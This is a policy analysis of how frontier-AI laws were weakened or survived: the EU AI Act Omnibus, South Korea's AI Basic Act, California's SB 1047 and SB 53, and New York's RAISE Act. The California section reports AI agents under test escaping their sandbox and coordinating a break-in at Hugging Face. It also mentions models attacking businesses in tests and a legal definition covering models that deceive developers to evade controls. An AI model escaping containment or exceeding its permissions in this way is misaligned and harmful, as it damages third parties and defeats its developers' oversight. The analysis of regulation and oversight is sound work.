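The AI Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026. As each date approached, companies and governments asked for more time.

In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The request covered the rules on high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, or as safety parts of products. It also covered the rules on general-purpose models, including the 10^25 duties, which were due to start a month later. The Commission refused within days, and the duties began on August 2 as planned. Mistral signed the code of practice after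 signing the letter.

From then on, the pressure focused on the rules for high-risk systems. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the simplification drive, called in September for a pause on those rules. In November, France and Germany backed a 12-month delay. The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025. It would start the high-risk rules only once technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. It would not change Articles 51 to 55.

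Parliament and the Council replaced the moving start date with the fixed final dates. They had hoped to agree in April 2026 but disagreed over Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. They disputed which products should follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on May 7. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* (2026), a legal commentary, describes the agreement as a decision to preserve the timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission had never asked to move that timetable, though the description implies that it had been in serious danger.

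Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, replacing its March amendments (European Parliament, 2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

### What the adopted text changed

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the lawmakers' reasons in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Standards for high-risk systems, national authorities and the bodies meant to check compliance were all late, so companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. This concern about readiness does not fit the general-purpose chapter well, because that chapter had a code of practice and a single regulator, the AI Office.

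High-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, now have to comply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems that are part of regulated products have until August 2, 2028, a delay of a year. The postponed duties are heavy ones, covering risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and none of them depends on training compute.

The regulation also permanently lightened several duties. It moved machinery to the group of products governed mainly by their own safety laws, and it narrowed the definition of a "safety component" so that software for convenience or quality control no longer counts. Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, can file simpler technical documentation.

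The most telling permanent cut was to the AI literacy duty. Since February 2025 the Act had required every company that provides or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff understood them well enough. Although companies didn't have to submit anything to a regulator, the recitals call the duty a burden, particularly for smaller businesses. The new text requires companies only to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any level of understanding. The Commission had wanted to go further and make literacy mainly a task for itself and national governments.

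Elsewhere, the simplification law made the Act stricter. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the Office can now inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

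The amendments change only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to Articles 51 to 55, which stand as they did in 2024. The new paragraph, in Article 56, covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice and drops an earlier option to give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act. Under the amended Article 97, Parliament and the Council still delegate the power to change the compute threshold to the Commission.

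| Duty | Weight | Compute threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model | Light | 10^25 | Kept |
| Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure the model | Heavy | 10^25 | Kept |
| Publish a summary of training content | Light | None in the Act | Kept |
| Meet the high-risk requirements | Heavy | None | Postponed and partly narrowed |
| Ensure staff AI literacy | Light | None | Narrowed |
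| Register systems the provider considers exempt | Light | None | Narrowed |
| Mark AI-generated content | Moderate | None | Postponed to December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Keep to the list of banned practices | Heavy | None | Extended |

The Act sets no compute threshold for the training summary, but the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

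### The dispute over registration

The Commission tried to abolish one visibility duty. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system is used in a listed area, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its assessment and, under Article 49(2), register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal kept the written assessment but deleted the registration requirement.

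This had some merit. If the provider is right that the system poses no significant risk, it seems odd to make the provider register it because the strict rules do not apply. National authorities could still ask to see the provider's assessment.

But an authority can only ask a company it knows about. A provider saves a great deal of money if it judges its own case in its favour, and others need the database to notice a doubtful decision. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the registration, and civil society groups did too.

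Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirements but simplified them. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", though the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Parliament and the Council simplified them by deleting two of the nine items that a provider had to enter: a short summary of why the provider thinks the system is exempt, and the list of countries where the system is available.

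A company that sells software for sorting job applications might claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Its entry will give its name, the product, the intended purpose and the exemption it relies on. The entry will not show a regulator in Portugal whether the product is sold there, or why sorting applications counts as merely procedural. The regulator will know whom to ask, which was the main concern, but the public will learn much less.

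The registration duty is also unlikely to have any effect soon. The exemption is part of the classification rules, which are postponed, so providers presumably have nothing to exempt themselves from until December 2027. The duty itself is not formally postponed, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The classification rules are in the first section and registration is in the fifth.

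The European Commission, which had proposed the AI Act, tried to remove a cheap disclosure duty, and other EU institutions blocked the removal. This is some evidence against the suspicion that light duties are vulnerable because nobody bothers to defend them. But the duty's low cost did not protect it from attack. The same simplification drive cut EU sustainability reporting by companies, so disclosure duties were not generally safe from cuts.

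### Why the 10^25 duties came through

The AI Act's light notification duty and its far heavier duties came under the same pressure, and all of them survived unchanged. On that evidence, being light did not help the notification duty survive.

This result is weaker than it may appear, because few people with influence were asking for changes to the general-purpose chapter after the summer of 2025, so the Omnibus did not test it very hard. The duties also survived the open letter, which was a harder test, but that pressure came from outside the legislature and lasted a few weeks. Nobody made a determined attempt to cut the chapter, and such an attempt might have removed Article 55 while sparing the notice.

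The duties that survived intact seem to differ from the others mostly in how few companies they affect. The literacy duty applied to practically every business that uses AI, and the high-risk rules apply to a great many, including the European manufacturers who signed the open letter. The 10^25 duties apply to a small number of very large developers, most of them American. A compute threshold may therefore protect even a demanding duty by limiting how many companies it affects. The American order is a reason for caution about this explanation, because it covered at most 15 companies and still did not survive.

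Readiness also mattered. The largest developers had signed a code that explained how to follow the general-purpose rules, so lawmakers could not easily call those rules unworkable. Providers of high-risk systems, by contrast, had no finished standards to follow.

The notice and the heavier duties would also tend to survive together, because the notice tells the AI Office which companies owe the Article 55 duties. Abolishing it would save a developer almost nothing and would make the rest of the chapter harder to enforce. The reports under Biden's order were not tied to any further duties. The EU's lighter duty may have been safer because it serves heavier ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect if being light were what protected a duty.

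### From paper duties to enforcement

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Omnibus did not change that date either.

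The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. It said the systemic-risk rules cover dangers that had recently drawn public attention, including threats to cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control. The announcement does not give the number of notifications or name any model the Commission has designated, so it is hard to judge how well the notification duty works, or whether the Commission has ever had to designate a model whose provider had not notified it.

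The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before that month as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, but that must be wrong, because the news service MLex reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

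The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but Mondaq reports that its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A later headline from the Swiss site cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other businesses during tests that went wrong.

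The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. Some of them may have more time to comply because they have only older models. Even so, the summary is one of the lightest duties in the chapter, and a year after it began to apply, dozens of companies had apparently not carried it out, even though it was still law.

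Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. To send them, the AI Office needed to know which providers had such models. Notices under Article 52 are the obvious source, though the Office could have learned much the same from the code's signatories and public estimates of compute.

A company that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also asks experts to advise the Office on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, a term that suggests evaluators working inside the companies. So far, the regulator is most actively developing the heavier duties linked to the threshold.

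### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure and the same as the American one. The decree adds criteria on how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people, so a system that crosses 10^26 is not always covered.

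A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Because the developer is reporting on substantive duties, the Korean trigger, like the European one, is not reporting-only. The Act has no separate duty to notify the government of a large training run.

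Korean companies also asked for a delay. In April 2025 a member of the Assembly introduced a bill to suspend the Act's main regulatory provisions for three years, but the Assembly did not pass it before the Act took effect. The science ministry instead announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

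South Korea kept the heavy duties on schedule but postponed their enforcement, much as the EU had done for its general-purpose models from 2025 to 2026. The grace period runs until January 2027 at the earliest. Even after that, a company that breaks the safety duties faces a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

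## Why did California pass SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed?

The EU and South Korea each put light and heavy duties into one law. California's Legislature passed them in separate bills a year apart, which makes it easier to see how much the weight of the duties mattered. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both started from a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53's lighter duties probably explain most of the difference, but the heavier duties in SB 1047 were not the main reason Newsom gave for the veto.

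### What the two bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to secure a model, write a safety plan and build a way to shut the model down before training began. It would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the plan and the duty to follow it, but dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state decide whether the plan was good enough.

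| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Money line | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| Changes to the threshold | By state regulation, every year | Only by a new statute, after yearly recommendations |
| Testing | Assess the model for critical harm before use | Describe the company's own approach and summarize the results |
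| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the attorney general can seek damages | Civil penalties only |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Cloud providers | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | None |
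| Published plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

The biggest difference between the bills is probably the standard of care. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and a court could have compared one company's precautions with its competitors'. Under SB 53, a court can ask whether a large developer published its framework, described it truthfully and followed it, so a company that writes a thin framework and follows it closely has complied.

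The penalties also differ more than the table suggests. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused injury or property damage or threatened public safety. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million regardless of the model's cost, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for frontier developers below that threshold.

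SB 53 covers more than SB 1047 in a few respects. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations in the earlier example would cost about $98 million, which is just below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, but SB 53 covers it. SB 53 also added transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and a channel for the public to report incidents.

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought its critics exaggerated how burdensome it was. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes SB 53 better than SB 1047, which would also have banned risky releases and required a shutdown capability and yearly audits.

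### What Newsom objected to

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, first objected to which models the bill covered. He wrote that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He did not single out the shutdown capability, the audits or the liability rules as reasons for the veto.

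On its own, this is an argument for a wider law. SB 1047 would have partly addressed it by letting a state agency revise the compute threshold every year. But the bill fixed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less.

Governor Newsom's second complaint was that the bill imposed heavy duties regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The developer of a large model that only summarized emails would have had the same duties as the developer of one that helped run a power grid. Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

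Newsom disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He also wrote that the state should adopt safety protocols and set severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, which suggests he wanted more than disclosure.

SB 53 does not fix the first defect Newsom described in SB 1047. It has the same compute threshold and exempts companies below a revenue threshold from most of its duties. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this might require another law. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, used Newsom's argument against SB 53. They wrote that the bill should consider a model's risk, not its developer's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a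 small firm with a powerful model. Newsom signed the bill despite their objection.

One could conclude that Newsom's argument about small models was never his real reason for the veto. A kinder reading is that he accepted a crude threshold for disclosure but not for stringent standards, much as Heim and Koessler advised. That reading explains his second complaint better than his first, because a disclosure law that covers only the largest models can also make the public feel safer than it should. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their opposition may have counted for more than either argument, though this is a guess about his motive.

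### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets passages from the group's June 2025 final report beside the bill, so it is fairly easy to see what Wiener took from the report.

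The experts thought no single number was adequate as a threshold. They pointed to the EU's rules, which let the regulator consider factors other than compute. They wanted lawmakers to be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. They also cautioned against ordinary company-level thresholds such as size, which could miss a firm like DeepSeek and catch a large company from another industry that was only trying out AI.

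SB 53 mostly did not follow the experts' advice. It relies on one compute figure and adds a company-level threshold of the kind they had warned about. The Department of Technology may recommend a different measure, including one based on capabilities, but its first recommendations are not due until January 2027.

Wiener followed the advice on disclosure more closely. The experts wanted companies to explain the risks of their models, the measures they took and how those measures related to the risks. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. They proposed compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, and protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. SB 53 has a version of each. The experts also stressed independent evaluation, but under the final bill companies only have to describe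 how they use it.

The report probably mattered more as political support than as a design for the bill. Newsom had asked for evidence, and people he had chosen supplied it. Wiener could then present SB 53 as carrying out their recommendations, even where it did not follow them.

### The bill got lighter on the way

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. As late as July, its official subject was whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, before the working group had finished, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on the later disclosure duties.

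In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down and, from 2030, to undergo yearly outside audits. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither requirement is in the law. By September, legislators had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and taken away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. But they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

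The committee's September analysis described the cuts as a response to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, more bluntly attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 was light partly because its supporters had already given up the heavier duties to get it through. The record therefore can't show what would have happened to a heavier bill, such as one that kept the 2030 audits, which Newsom might also have signed.

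### Votes and positions

SB 1047 passed the Legislature and was stopped by the governor's veto. The Assembly passed it 49–15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. SB 53 had somewhat more support. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favor, and the Senate's last vote was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than SB 1047 received.

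Companies changed their positions more than legislators did. Anthropic thought the benefits of SB 1047 likely outweighed the costs but found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). A year later, it supported SB 53 outright. Its letter to the committee favored disclosure requirements over the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed similar practices.

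Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, though Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53 as well, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. But neither they nor Google appear under their own names among the bill's registered opponents. Trade associations such as CCIA, to which Google and Meta belong, registered their opposition instead.

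SB 53's lighter requirements reduced the opposition but did not end it. The associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also thought quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary, and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal them.

SB 53's supporters were much the same as SB 1047's. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53, which labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety organizations supported. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other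 states when he signed it. Several legislatures have since treated it as one.

Lighter duties are the best single explanation for why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, since the bills had the same author, governor and compute threshold. The lighter duties made it possible for Anthropic to support SB 53 and harder for its competitors to attack it, because the bill required roughly what they said they were already doing. The working group's report also helped, and its effect can't be separated from that of the lighter duties.

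### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and made the biggest developers' voluntary frameworks a legal obligation. The incident-reporting duty is harder to assess because the reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, companies may have filed reports even if the state has not mentioned any.

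The first public accusation came within six weeks. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 sets no safety standard for releasing a model, so such a claim has to rest on what a company promised in its own framework, or on what it published or failed to publish.

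Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta has been building up an AI oversight program to give his office more in-house expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His most serious case so far began with an incident that, on the state's reading of the law, SB 53 did not require anyone to report.

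### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and apparently no human had expressly told them to do any of this. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and that one of the models was unreleased. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

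In this incident, a developer lost control of its own systems, which then attacked another company. That is close to what the people who wrote SB 53 said they feared. But on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The reason lies in the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

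| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The right kind of conduct, but apparently far too little damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
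| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The test here was meant to measure hacking skills, so the exclusion probably does not apply. It is less clear whether exploiting a software flaw to escape counts as deceiving the developer. One could also argue that hundreds of agents joining an unauthorized attack shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, or that a break-in at one company falls far short of $1 billion in damage, and no court has ruled on the point. Snow spoke before METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on August 26, so he may not have known everything about how the agents behaved.

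Both abandoned texts would have been more likely to cover the breach. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" as an incident, and the cost of dealing with a break-in might well have qualified. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report such an event. The gap in the law therefore came from narrowing the definition of an incident, not from choosing reports over tests and audits, because a light reporting duty can still cover many kinds of incident. Newsom signed a narrower law that did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

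Even a broader definition would have had limits, because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, which gives a company that monitors its tests badly more time. In this case, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

The breach still had legal consequences. SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place and requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, that would be a violation whether or not the incident was reportable. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He told an interviewer that his team was also "looking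 very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

California has since sued OpenAI over the hacking, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. Bonta accused the company of disregarding public safety and putting profit ahead of people's interests. The lawsuit is a heavier measure than anything in SB 53's reporting rules, and the state could bring it without a report from OpenAI because the facts were already public.

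### Has California stayed light?

On August 22, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring during training and evaluation and stricter cybersecurity rules (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI risked little by asking, because it did so twelve days after the hearing, with little more than a week left in the legislative session. The request is still some evidence that a company's objections to heavier duties can weaken quickly after something goes wrong.

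In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, neither required frontier developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers with a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. If the final versions keep that structure, California has moved towards grade 4 on the scale of duties without reaching it.

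The bills could still make a compulsory audit easier to pass later. In 2025 the Assembly committee wanted to wait until 2030 because there were too few auditors, and a register and a market for certificates would weaken that reason. California had usually dropped audit requirements. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2028 in a draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in 2024. The final bill moved the date up to 2026, but it was vetoed. SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but that requirement was removed before the vote.

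California has been less restrained in regulating AI when the rules do not depend on compute. It recently enacted laws on children's safety with companion chatbots and on toys that contain chatbots. SB 53 still contains the main duties for frontier models, and those duties remain fairly light.

### Does disclosure do anything?

Critics complain that SB 53 mostly requires large companies to carry on as before. A company may even weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Critics can now also cite the law's record. The incident-reporting duty contributed nothing to what the public learned about the most prominent AI incident of the law's first year, which came from the victim, the developer and outside investigators.

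Anthropic had already given the main reply in its letter of support. Companies that disclose voluntarily can stop, and competition gives them a growing reason to. With a legal duty to disclose, no company loses ground to a competitor by being open. The duty to follow the framework also gives the attorney general something definite to enforce, which the same promises in a blog post would not.

The reply is convincing about disclosure and less so about safety. A company under competitive pressure cannot lawfully stop publishing a framework, but it can publish a weaker one. The law may slightly encourage this, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. For companies of this size, the fine is probably too small to have much effect on how they write their frameworks. Embarrassment may matter more, because a company that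 deletes a specific safety commitment now has to explain publicly why.

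## What happened to frontier AI bills in other states?

By the end of 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California in regulating the developers of frontier models. Utah's House had considered a similar bill but did not pass it. Colorado's 2024 law had no compute threshold and instead covered AI systems that make important decisions about people. New York and Colorado replaced their strictest duties with disclosure requirements before those duties had any practical effect. Illinois started with disclosure requirements and added outside audits.

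### New York drops its ban

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban first among the differences between the New York bill and SB 53. The bill had originally required third-party audits too, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

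Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it through a follow-up law, known as a chapter amendment. New York governors often sign bills on such terms. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It repealed the original text and replaced it with one very close to SB 53, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows.

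| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Amended, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Money line | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| Small models distilled from frontier models | Covered if the compute cost more than $5 million | Not covered separately |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
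| Safety plan | Must specify reasonable protections and detailed tests | Must describe the company's own approach |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

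The ban was vague, and lawmakers responded to Hochul's complaint by removing the standard and letting each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They could instead have defined an unreasonable risk more closely or listed the tests a model had to pass. A developer must still publish its framework and follow it, so the law fell from grade 5 to grade 3 on the scale of duties.

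The amendment also dropped the rule on distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The original rule could cover a capable model that used far fewer than 10^26 operations. It sensibly addressed one of the known ways around a compute threshold and Newsom's worry about small models. Under the amended law, a distilled model is covered only if it crosses the threshold itself.

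Some of the changes broadened the law. It now covers risks to 50 people instead of 100, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that lawmakers removed a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

The ban may have been in force for about a week. The original law was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. Strictly, the ban would then count as repealed, but that week is not a test of its durability because everyone knew a replacement was coming.

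New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait to finish its own investigation. But New York copied California's four definitions of an incident almost word for word. If California was right that the Hugging Face breach fell outside those definitions, New York's law probably would not have required a report either, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference.

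In a statement in the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, called the result the strongest AI transparency law in the country. That was a fair claim in December 2025, though his original bill would have required more than transparency.

### What registration requires

New York's main addition to California's approach is a registration requirement. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

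The statement lists the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, so it may have nobody to list. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes the names of the companies that have filed.

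Registration is in substance a grade 1 duty. A company may not operate without it, as with a license, but the law does not let DIGIT refuse a complete statement because it thinks a model is dangerous. The penalty is also light. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file, which comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to register.

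The fee may matter more than the form, because developers will pay for a New York office whose staff work on these filings every day. A future governor could still weaken the office, but not simply by leaving it out of the budget.

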